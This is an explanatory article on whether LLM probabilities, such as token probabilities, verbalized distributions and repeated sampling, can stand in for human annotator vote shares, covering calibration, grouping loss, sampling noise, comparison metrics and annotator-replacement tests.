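# Can LLM confidence scores and soft labels replace human probability judgments?

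## What human and LLM probabilities are probabilities of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers increasingly use LLMs in place of human annotators, who read texts and sort them into categories, such as hate speech or not hate speech. Annotators often disagree about the same text, and because the split between them is informative, some projects collect five, fifty or a hundred judgments of every item. An LLM can return a number for the same item, such as "70% hate speech", from a single query. Whether that number can replace the human judgments depends first on what it is a probability of.

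Replacing human judgments with LLM outputs is appealing because of cost and scale. CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 judgments each, took more than 500,000 human judgments to build. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that researchers should collect such data by default, but concede that it is scarce and usually costs more than collecting one label per item. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that collections of news articles or party manifestos are often too large for people to annotate by hand.

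### One comment, 60 votes to 40

Suppose 100 annotators read the same comment from an online forum, under the same written instructions. Sixty call it hateful and 40 do not.

A *hard label* assigns an item a single category. Here, majority vote gives the hard label "hateful" and drops the 40 dissenting votes from the dataset. A *soft label* gives a probability for each category, in this case 0.6 and 0.4, whether the numbers come from a crowd, a single annotator, or an LLM.

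The *annotator distribution* is the share of a defined group of people, such as all adult users of the forum, who would choose each category. Nobody observes it directly, but the 60 and the 40 are vote shares from a sample that estimate it. Three votes out of five would also give an estimate of 0.6, but a much less precise one.

The *posterior probability* is the probability of a class given the item. For two classes, it is η(x) = P(y=1|x), where x is the comment and y=1 means that it is hateful. A *confidence score* is a number meant to indicate how likely a model's answer is to be correct. If an LLM answers "hateful" and adds "90%", we can't tell from the number alone whether it is a confidence score or a guess at how many people would agree.

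Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found that researchers interpret the same model output sometimes as the model's chance of being right and sometimes as variation among people. They ask whether an even spread of probability over all the labels means that every label is a plausible reading of the text or that nobody should trust the prediction. They also collected published explanations of calibration that fit both interpretations. A common one says that an event with a 70% probability should occur 70% of the time, but the "event" could be a person choosing the label or the model getting the answer right.

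### Four quantities that share two names

"The human probability" and "the model's confidence" can each refer to more than one of the quantities below.

| Quantity | What it is the chance of | Value for the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | A random member of the group chooses "hateful" | 60% |
| One person's stated certainty | That person's own answer is right, as they see it | Varies by person; could be 95% in either camp |
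| True class probability η(x) | The comment belongs to the class, under some definition of the class | 60% if the class means "what a random annotator would answer"; otherwise unknown |
| The LLM's chance of being right | The LLM's answer, "hateful", matches the reference label | 100% against the majority label; 60% against one random annotator |

The share of people who choose a label can differ from their average certainty in it. In an example from *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), every annotator is 51% sure that an image belongs to one class and 49% sure that it belongs to another. They all vote for the first class, so its vote share is 100%, while their average certainty in it is 51%. With M annotators, the vote share for class k is (1/M) Σ 1[annotator m picks k], where 1[·] is 1 if the annotator picks k and 0 otherwise.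 The average certainty is (1/M) Σ pₖᵐ, where pₖᵐ is the probability that annotator m gives to k. The two averages would tend to agree if people voted at random in proportion to their own certainty, but people who have to pick one label pick the one they think is likelier.

People can also disagree when each of them is confident. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five annotators judged whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 6. Mean confidence was 5.39 on items where all five agreed and 4.67 on items that split three to two, the same 60/40 division as the comment. The researchers suggest that such splits can reflect "confidently held competing interpretations", and the small drop in confidence fits that reading.

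How closely annotators' confidence follows their disagreement seems to depend on the task. *Emotion Ratings* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2021) found that confidence did approximate disagreement when people separated emotional sentences from neutral ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports almost no relation for ratings of how subjective a text is (a correlation of −0.09). People's numerical estimates of their own certainty are also poorly calibrated, according to cognitive science work cited in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026). Its annotators therefore answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each category instead of giving percentages.

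### When the vote share equals the true class probability

Whether 60% is also η(x) depends on what y stands for. If y is the label that a randomly chosen member of some population would give under fixed conditions, then η(x) is the annotator distribution by definition, and we can estimate it from the votes of randomly drawn members who work independently under those conditions. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from this ideal case, in which each hard label is an independent draw from the posterior and the average approaches η(x) as the number of labels grows.

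The equality no longer holds if the people or the conditions change. For example, the photographs in CIFAR-10H come from an older dataset whose labels, Ushio and colleagues note, were effectively assigned before the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw the shrunken versions, so their vote shares include doubt caused by the blur and overstate the uncertainty of the original labels. Ushio and colleagues call such soft labels "corrupted", and they put a doctor's subjective confidence and an LLM's probability in the same category.

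The equality also fails when y is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's vote. For example, 60% of dermatologists might call a mole malignant from a photograph. A biopsy determines whether they are right, and η(x), the share of malignant moles among all those that would look like this one, could be 20% or 90%.

No independent test can establish whether a post is hate speech. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish tasks with a "global" truth, where each item has one correct label, from tasks with "individual" truths, where each annotator has a stable standard of their own. For example, two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive and each give the same answer when asked again. Chew and colleagues propose checking where annotators disagree. A single truth is plausible if the disagreement is concentrated on items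 that confuse everybody, but not if it follows lasting differences between annotators. They expect most real tasks to be a mixture.

For the individual kind, "the true probability that this comment is hateful" seems to mean only the share of people who find it hateful. Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the annotation distribution is itself the correct target for a model, not a noisy estimate of something else. This argument is convincing as long as the instructions stay fixed. However, Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying an underspecified codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) raised agreement, both among people and between people and LLMs. Part of a 60/40 split can therefore come from the instructions and shrink when someone rewrites them. The 60% depends on the comment, the group of annotators and the codebook, and an LLM's 80% may measure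 something slightly different.

A machine's soft labels do not necessarily approximate human votes. Pavlovic and colleagues studied images that a generative model had blended from two handwritten digits, with labels derived from a digit classifier's probabilities. They had people relabel a subset, and the human majority differed from the original label on about 33% of the images, compared with about 3% for ordinary handwritten digits.

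### Calibration is weaker than the posterior

Calibration is the usual test of whether a probability deserves trust. Write c(x) for the number a model gives to item x, and let y be 1 or 0. The model is calibrated if

c(x) = E[y | c(x)],

where E stands for the average. In words: gather all the items that received 0.7, and 70% of them turn out positive. Equality with the posterior is a stricter demand,

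c(x) = E[y | x],

because it has to hold for each item and not merely for the group of items that happen to share a score. A model that outputs the posterior is always calibrated, since averaging η(x) over items that all have the same η(x) gives back that value. The reverse does not hold.

Ushio and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a constant prediction. Suppose that 10% of a forum's comments are hateful and a program outputs 0.1 for every comment without reading any. The program is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the comments it scores at 0.1 are hateful, but it gives the disputed comment the same score as a death threat or a soup recipe.

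Less extreme versions are harder to spot. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a calibrated cancer-risk model that scores a group of patients at 0.6. Sixty percent of the group do have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The score is right for the group and wrong for every patient in it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error *grouping loss*, and it appears as a separate term when one takes apart the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. With C for the actual share of positives among items with the same score,

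E[(c − y)²] = E[(c − C)²] + E[(C − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)].

The first term on the right is the calibration error, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is irreducible randomness. If the two subgroups of patients are equally large, the calibration error is 0, the grouping loss is 0.16 and the irreducible randomness is 0.08, for a Brier score of 0.24. The grouping loss, two thirds of the score, is avoidable error that a calibration test would miss.

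LLM confidence scores have the same weakness. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) includes a case where standard calibration improved the Brier score while the grouping loss rose by a fifth. A good calibration result alone is not enough for anyone who needs η(x) for each item, for example to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach.

### Perfect calibration that misses 40 people

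The base-rate program is calibrated but uninformative. A model can also be calibrated, predict the majority label correctly every time, and still misrepresent the annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item where 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has zero calibration error, but anyone who reads the 100% as a forecast of the vote will miss the 40% who chose the other label.

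If annotators split 60/40 in favor of "hateful" on each of 100 comments, the majority label is "hateful" every time. A model that always answers "hateful" with 100% confidence matches all 100 majority labels, so its confidence equals its accuracy. Scored against one randomly chosen annotator per comment, the same model is right about 60 times, and its confidence is about 40 points too high. A second model that always answers "hateful" with 60% confidence has about the right confidence when scored against random annotators, but is 40 points underconfident when scored against majority labels.

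Ni and colleagues conclude that calibration and the modeling of disagreement are "orthogonal abilities", but the two goals conflict on contested items when the reference is a majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgments on each item about whether one sentence follows from another. An oracle that outputs the exact human vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 against majority labels. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. An ordinary trained classifier scored 0.14 and so looked better, although it matched the human shares much less well.

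Fitting a model's confidence to majority labels can therefore make it match the distribution of annotators' labels less well. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70/30 on one cluster of items and the other items are unambiguous. A standard correction fitted on majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against labels drawn from the annotator distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. Every item in the ambiguous cluster has the same majority label, so the correction pushed the model toward certainty on items that divided the annotators.

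### Which quantity each use needs

Soft labels used as training data teach a second model how people divide over an item, so they should match the share of people who choose each label. If people disagreed but the LLM supplying the labels was highly confident in the majority label, the second model would learn to understate the disagreement.

In *evaluation*, LLMs grade the output of other systems or choose between two chatbot answers in place of human judges. If only the majority choice matters, a researcher can use the LLM's chance of being right to decide which cases to hand to a person. Ni and colleagues want contested cases flagged for human oversight too, which requires an estimate of how human judges would split.

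*Estimating task difficulty* means estimating how much error the best possible classifier would still make. This is the most demanding of these uses because it requires the true class probability for every item.

*Social-science measurement* can use LLM probabilities without assuming that they are calibrated to human judgments. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) consider researchers who classify comments or news sentences and then use the results in a regression, for instance to compare hate speech across platforms. Their method defines the quantity of interest through human-coded categories and uses human labels for a sample to correct the LLM's errors. The LLM's probabilities therefore only have to carry some information about what the human coders would have decided.

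## Collecting human judgments and measuring the gap

To measure how far an LLM's probabilities are from human judgment, a researcher needs votes on a sample of the same items from the people whose judgment the LLM is supposed to replace. Mistakes in collecting those votes are easy to misread as LLM errors.

### Building the human reference

An annotator distribution describes a particular group, so the researcher should define that group before collecting any votes, for example as adult users of the forum. In many existing datasets, the group is probably closer to whoever took the job on a crowdsourcing site that week. Pooling votes can also hide disagreement between subgroups. If 90% of one half of the users and 30% of the other half find a comment hateful, the pooled share is 60%, which describes neither half. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a single distribution for all annotators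 is a simplification, and that even the votes from one experiment may come from several subpopulations.

People and the LLM should see the same material. CIFAR-10H shows the risk of a mismatch. Its annotators saw only the shrunken photographs and also had a harder task. According to Ushio and colleagues, the makers of the original dataset searched the internet for the name of a class and asked people only to remove the wrong images, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators had to choose the class themselves. When Ushio and colleagues used the CIFAR-10H votes to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, the estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing classifier. More votes per image would not have fixed this, because they would only have measured the disagreement about blurry images more precisely. A text project makes the same mistake if annotators see each comment below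 the video it responds to but the LLM gets only the comment.

A fair comparison gives people and the LLM the same instructions as well as the same material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a pilot they asked annotators one overall question, and agreement was poor (0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then split the task into two yes/no questions, which asked whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. They reused the human guidelines word for word in the LLM's prompt. GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of about 26,000 comments as hostile with the two questions, and 30.2% with a single overall question. A researcher who gave people one version and the LLM the other could easily mistake that gap of about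 eight points for a difference between human and machine judgment.

Finally, the dataset should keep every individual vote, with an identifier for the annotator and, where possible, the group they belong to. Majority voting discards dissenting votes, and so do statistical methods for combining votes that assume each item has one true label.

### The noise floor

Vote shares from small panels are imprecise. If a share p of the population would call a comment hateful and m randomly chosen members vote independently, the observed share has a standard error of

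sqrt(p(1 − p)/m).

If 60% of people find a comment hateful, the share of votes calling it hateful has a standard deviation of about 0.22 with 5 votes and 0.05 with 100. The difference between two independent panels of the same size has a standard deviation √2 times as large, because both panels are noisy.

| Votes per panel | Standard error of one panel's share (p = 0.6) | Standard deviation of the difference between two panels |
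|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If one panel of five splits 60/40 on whether a comment is hateful, a second panel from the same population could easily split 80/20 or 40/60. In about 32% of such panels, the majority would choose "not hateful". An LLM that differs from a five-person panel by 0.2 on this comment may therefore match the population perfectly.

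Averaging over many comments does not remove the problem, because absolute differences are never negative and so can't cancel out. An LLM that stated exactly 60% for every comment of this kind would still miss the five-vote shares by 0.17 on average. This 0.17 is a *noise floor*, and a gap smaller than it can't count as evidence against the LLM. The floor is lower in datasets with many clear items, where even small panels agree. Squared differences are easier to handle because their expected noise is p(1 − p)/m, which a researcher can estimate from the observed share p̂ as p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1) and subtract.

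Another way to estimate the floor is to score people as if they were a model. Baan and colleagues did this with ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgments per item. They drew 20 of the 100 judgments on each item, treated the resulting shares as predictions, and measured their distance from the shares among all 100. Two such samples had almost identical distributions of errors, while a trained classifier made far more large errors. This method puts the floor slightly too low because the 20 judgments are also among the 100.

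Small panels also produce shares of exactly 0% or 100%, which are rarely believable. A common remedy is to add one imaginary vote on each side. With k votes for "hateful" out of m, the smoothed estimate is

(k + 1)/(m + 2).

Smoothing changes five votes out of five to 6/7, or 0.86, but barely moves 60 out of 100, which becomes 0.598. The formula gives the mean of a Beta-Binomial posterior, which is a distribution over the possible values of p, assuming every value was equally likely before the votes were counted. Hakimi and colleagues used a Beta-Binomial posterior to score classifiers against raw votes instead of majority labels. But smoothing pulls every item toward 50/50, so on a dataset where most comments are uncontroversial, it makes people look more divided than they are.

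### How many votes are enough

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the number of votes needed depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Kohli trained a small language model on ChaosNLI with soft labels built from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 votes per item, then compared its predictions on new items with the label shares from all 100 votes.

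Two measures gave different results. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ hₖ log(hₖ/qₖ), compares the share of human judgments in each category, hₖ, with the model's predicted probability, qₖ. *Entropy correlation* measures whether the model is uncertain about the same items that divide people. It is the Pearson correlation between human and model entropies across items. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, is zero when everyone agrees and, for two categories, reaches 1 at an even split.

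| Votes per training item | Share of the possible improvement in KL divergence | Share of the possible improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

On this scale, 0% is the result of training on majority labels and 100% is the result with 100 votes. Kohli's explanation is that the largest category dominates KL divergence, and a few votes are enough to estimate its share. Entropy depends more on the small categories, which a panel of five can miss. The pattern was similar on a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Kohli calls that test exploratory and expects the pattern, but not the exact thresholds, to generalize. With ten votes per item, smoothing also closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence but only 87% of the gap in entropy correlation.

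These figures apply to training labels and don't show that ten votes are enough to *test* an LLM, because Kohli tested everything against 100 votes. In the same study, entropies computed from 3 votes correlated only 0.44 with those from all 100, compared with 0.74 for 10 votes and 0.85 for 20. An LLM that reproduced the 100-vote entropies exactly would therefore score just 0.44 against a three-vote reference. Kohli also kept the set of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether a limited budget is better spent on more votes per item or on more items.

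### Six measures on four comments

Suppose 100 people vote on each of four comments, and four imaginary LLMs state the percentage who would find each one hateful.

| Comment | People | Copy | Sharp | Blurred | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 90% | 75% | 40% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

Copy matches the human shares exactly. Sharp exaggerates every majority. Blurred stays fairly close to the human shares on each comment, but its splits are too even on the clear ones. Swapped gives the right splits with the categories reversed, which could happen if a prompt asked how many people would find the comment *acceptable* and nobody converted the answers.

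*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and with two categories it equals |p − q|. Ni and colleagues call the average of |p − q| "distributional alignment", though lower values mean closer alignment.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) also runs from 0 to 1 if the logarithms have base 2. It compares p and q with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and equals H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q). Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when a model gives 0% to a category that somebody chose, as Sharp does on three of the four comments.

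*Variance correlation* works like entropy correlation but uses p(1 − p), the variance of a single vote, in place of entropy. ECE and the Brier score compare probabilities with outcomes. The table shows ECE against the majority label, and the Brier score against both the majority label and the individual votes.

| Measure | Copy | Sharp | Blurred | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
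| JSD (lower is better) | 0 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.388 |
| Entropy correlation (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Variance correlation (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| ECE, majority label (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.188 | 0.813 |
| Brier score, majority label (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.678 |
| Brier score, individual votes (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.597 |

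Swapped gets the majority wrong on every comment but still has perfect entropy and variance correlations. A 20/80 split has the same entropy and the same variance (0.16) as an 80/20 split, so neither correlation distinguishes them. Both correlations are also insensitive to the overall level of disagreement. In an example from Ni and colleagues, people split 40% and 50% on two items and the model predicts 10% and 20%. The variance correlation is perfect, although the model understates the disagreement on both items.

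Blurred and Sharp show the opposite problem. Blurred is closer to the human shares by total variation distance and JSD, but it would be nearly useless for finding the comments that divide people. Sharp is worse on distance but would pick out comment C. Correlations are therefore more relevant for choosing which contested comments to send to human reviewers, while distances are more relevant for using the probabilities as soft labels. Reporting one correlation and one distance guards against both problems.

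Another flaw of total variation distance is that it rewards exaggeration when items have very few votes. If 60% of people find a comment hateful but the dataset keeps only one vote, an LLM estimate of 60% has an expected distance of 0.48 from that vote, while an estimate of 100% has a better expected distance of 0.40. The Brier score squares the differences, giving 0.24 for the accurate estimate and 0.40 for the exaggerated one, where lower is better. The Brier score against individual votes is therefore safer when votes are scarce.

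### The case against calibrating to the majority

By ECE, Sharp is by far the best of the four LLMs, and Copy does no better than Blurred. The oracle of Baan and colleagues scored worse than an ordinary classifier for the same reason. They argue that a model that outputs the exact human distribution should count as perfectly calibrated, which is hard to reject. Such a model always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only the majority's vote share. Its ECE is therefore the average share of people who chose another label, and the model could lower it only by outputting a distribution that differs from the human one.

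Baan and colleagues also examined the effect of optimizing for ECE with *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's internal scores by one constant to make all of its probabilities more or less extreme. On ChaosNLI, it cut a classifier's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Temperature scaling reduced both the number of very bad predictions and the number that matched the human shares almost exactly.

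One proposal is to drop majority labels and compare the model's probabilities with the human vote shares for each item, using total variation distance, the difference in entropy, and whether the model ranks the categories in the same order as the voters. This requires many votes per item, which most datasets lack.

The argument is convincing for anyone who reads the number as a forecast of votes, but weaker if the only question is whether the LLM's label will match the majority. The problem is the majority label, not calibration itself. Kohli uses a version of ECE that groups predictions by the probability they give a category, then compares each group's average probability with the average human vote share. Copy would get a perfect score of zero on this metric, though the metric can't detect grouping loss.

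### Comparing the LLM with a held-out annotator

None of these measures comes with a threshold for "good enough". *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes that an LLM may replace human annotators if it represents the group about as well as one of the annotators does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have labeled.

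It leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose Ann and Ben call a comment hateful, Carla does not, and the LLM answers "hateful". With Carla left out, the LLM agrees with both remaining people and Carla with neither, so the LLM wins. With Ann left out, the LLM and Ann each agree with Ben and not with Carla, and the tie counts in favor of both. Over all items, this gives the share on which the LLM does at least as well as the left-out person, ρ(LLM), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM, ρ(human). A statistical test then checks whether

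ρ(LLM) > ρ(human) − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests at once, the LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The test does not measure probabilities. The LLM gives a single label per item, and that label counts the same whether the LLM was 51% or 99% sure of it. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to give the majority label every time, which earns a perfect score of ρ(LLM) = 1. An LLM can therefore get the top result even though its labels reflect none of the minority votes in the dataset. In one set of summaries that annotators had rated from 1 to 5, the majority rating for consistency was 5 on 89% of items, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM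 that always answered 5, regardless of the summary, would pass. They suggest giving the rarer ratings more weight.

For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance between ratings, and the best strategy is to give the average. A researcher could therefore code the votes as 0 and 1 and enter the LLM's probability as a rating. The ideal answer would then be the share of people who voted 1. But the test would be far too lenient, because people can only answer 0 or 1. If 60 of 100 people voted 1 on a comment, any probability between about 20% and 100% would score at least as well as every one of them.

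A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and measures how much disagreement among the three rises. By default, the LLM passes if the increase is no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. The LLM still gives one label per item, and the paper leaves comparing whole distributions to future work.

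The test has two variants for researchers who care about disagreement. One also fails an LLM if adding it to the panel raises agreement above the level among people. This is a concern because agreement rose in 49 of the 71 cases where an LLM passed the standard test with step-by-step prompting. The other variant runs the test separately within each group of annotators. On a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four LLMs passed with all annotators pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

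## Getting a probability distribution out of an LLM

The same LLM can give very different probabilities for the same item, depending on how the researcher gets them. Some methods read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer or count its answers over repeated runs, while others ask the model to state a probability.

### Asking about the annotators or about the answer

"What share of annotators would call this comment hateful?" and "How sure are you that this comment is hateful?" are different questions. For the comment that split 60 to 40, an accurate answer to the first is 60%, while one to the second could be well above 90% if being right means matching the majority label. A researcher who wants vote shares should therefore ask for them, and specify who the annotators are and what instructions they had.

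### The methods and what they measure

*Token probabilities.* Before an LLM writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The researcher letters the categories A, B and C, asks for one letter, and reads the probabilities of those three tokens. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so the researcher divides by the total for the three letters:

qₖ = P(token k) / Σⱼ P(token j).

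Letters work better as answer options than category names, which can span several tokens or have variants ("hateful", "hate speech") that split the probability. The result is the probability that the model writes each letter next. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning usually leads to one letter, whose probability is then close to 1.

In the P(True) method, the researcher shows the model an item with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and computes P(True)/(P(True) + P(False)) from the token probabilities. The result estimates the chance that the proposed answer is right. The researcher can repeat this for every category, but the results don't necessarily add up to 1.

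With verbalized confidence, the model writes its answer and a number, such as "B, 85%". If there are three categories, this doesn't specify how the other 15% is split between the remaining two.

In a *verbalized distribution*, the model writes a probability for every category. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, prompted models to choose a label, consider their confidence in it, and then output only the full distribution. Some distributions did not sum to 1, but dividing each probability by the total fixes this. Some models also refused to assign emotions to certain sentences, and the researchers left out items that still failed after several attempts. In an annotation project, such refusals could remove the most contested items.

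In repeated sampling, the researcher sends the same prompt many times and calculates the share of calls that return each answer. If the model answers directly, these shares approach its token probabilities as the number of calls grows. If it reasons first, they also reflect variation in its reasoning from call to call. A share from 10 calls is as imprecise as one from a panel of 10 people.

One method is to have the model write a sequence of answers in a single call, such as ABBBAABC, where each letter stands for one simulated respondent. The letters are not independent draws, because each one depends on the letters before it. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of random sampling for this reason.

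*Pooling* averages the answers of several models, or of one model that plays several personas, such as a young woman or a retired man. Averaging removes only the errors that differ across the pool. If every model overstates a category's probability by 20 points, so does the average. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) therefore examines how much the LLMs on a panel differ in their errors relative to a human distribution.

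| Method | Access needed | Calls per item | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | 1 | How likely the model is to write each category |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2, or 1 per category | Chance that a proposed answer is right |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | 1 | Chance that the model's answer is right |
| Verbalized distribution | Text only | 1 | Vote shares or chances of being right, depending on the question |
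| Repeated sampling | Text only | Often 10 or more | How often the model gives each category |
| Written sequence | Text only | 1 | Vote shares in the group that the prompt describes |
| Pooling | Text only | 1 per model or persona | How answers vary across the pool |

Asking an LLM for its confidence can also change the label it gives. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that asking for confidence shifted the share of tweets that LLMs labeled as offensive or hateful, in different directions for different models. Labels collected with and without a confidence request are therefore not interchangeable.

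### One invented item

The numbers in the following example are invented. One hundred people read "A man in an apron stands behind a counter full of bread" and decide whether "The man is a baker" follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. An imaginary LLM answers the same item with each method.

| Source | Follows | Neither | Contradicts | Total variation distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
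| 100 human votes | 42% | 55% | 3% | – |
| Token probabilities | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Repeated sampling, 20 calls | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.40 |
| P(True), one call per category | 30% | 95% | 5% | – |
| P(True), divided by the total | 23% | 73% | 4% | 0.19 |
| Verbalized confidence | – | 85% | – | – |
| Verbalized distribution, own certainty | 10% | 88% | 2% | 0.33 |
| Verbalized distribution, share of annotators | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.12 |
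| Written sequence of 30 letters | 30% | 53% | 17% | 0.14 |
| One vote each from five models | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.25 |

Every method picks the same top category, so comparing only the labels would show no difference between them. Token probabilities and repeated sampling both reflect the model's own answer, which is nearly always "neither", and in both cases the model was not asked how people's answers would divide.

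### Temperature does not simulate different people

Repeated sampling looks like polling a crowd, so a natural response to answers that are too uniform is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. At temperature T, the probabilities become

qₖ(T) ∝ qₖ^(1/T).

At a temperature of 2, the imaginary model's 96% and 4% become 83% and 17%. Matching the human ratio of 55 to 42 would take a temperature of about 12, and commercial services generally allow at most 2. A researcher with access to token probabilities could get around that limit by applying the formula afterwards, but a temperature of 12 would also turn a 99/1 split on an uncontroversial item into roughly 60/40. The formula also never changes the order of the categories, so it can't correct the model when the model's most probable answer differs from the crowd's.

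People disagree because they read a sentence differently or have different standards, and the formula contains no information about either. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) collects 40 answers per text from each model, ten at each of four temperatures. It treats the share of answers for each label only as an estimate of the model's own output distribution.

Temperature often has little effect. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), an LLM set to a temperature of 1.0 rated people's abilities, and in some conditions all its responses were identical. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared simulated survey answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and found very similar distributions.

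More variety can also make the answers less like people's. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) had models respond to cue words with the first word that came up. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave 33.8 different responses per cue, close to the 38.4 that people gave, while Qwen gave only 2.6. But the responses generally became less typical of people as the temperature rose.

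However, a higher temperature can help. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated laboratory experiments from operations management with LLMs, and in the one it uses as an example, raising the temperature spread out the answers and brought them closer to the human distribution. Flattening a distribution helps if its main fault is that it is too narrow, but a researcher needs human data to know whether it is and how much to flatten it.

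### The first broad comparison

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities, written sequences of 30 answers and verbalized distributions on the same questions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Opus and Haiku, and Llama 3 70B.

The questions came from three sources: 100 contentious items from US opinion polls, 100 international survey items on which countries disagree, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a set of 235. The models had to reproduce the answers of a particular group, such as Democrats, women or the residents of a country. The prompt either just named the group (*persona steering*) or also gave the group's real answer distributions on up to five other questions (*few-shot steering*).

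For the US polls and the book survey, Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess how each group had answered. Across these two datasets and both kinds of prompt, the mean total variation distance from the real distributions was 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized distributions, 0.237 for its written sequences, and 0.250 for the crowd workers' guesses. Every model except GPT-3.5 beat the crowd workers when it verbalized a distribution.

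Meister and colleagues do not consider this a success. People are poor at predicting the opinions of the other political party, and nobody would base a survey on respondents' guesses about other respondents. A distance of 0.204 also means about a fifth of the probability is on the wrong answers.

The averages over all three datasets show how much the method matters for a single model:

| GPT-4, all three datasets | Mean total variation distance |
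|---|---|
| Verbalized distribution | 0.229 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 |
| Written sequence | 0.278 |
| Equal probability for every answer (no model) | 0.363 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |

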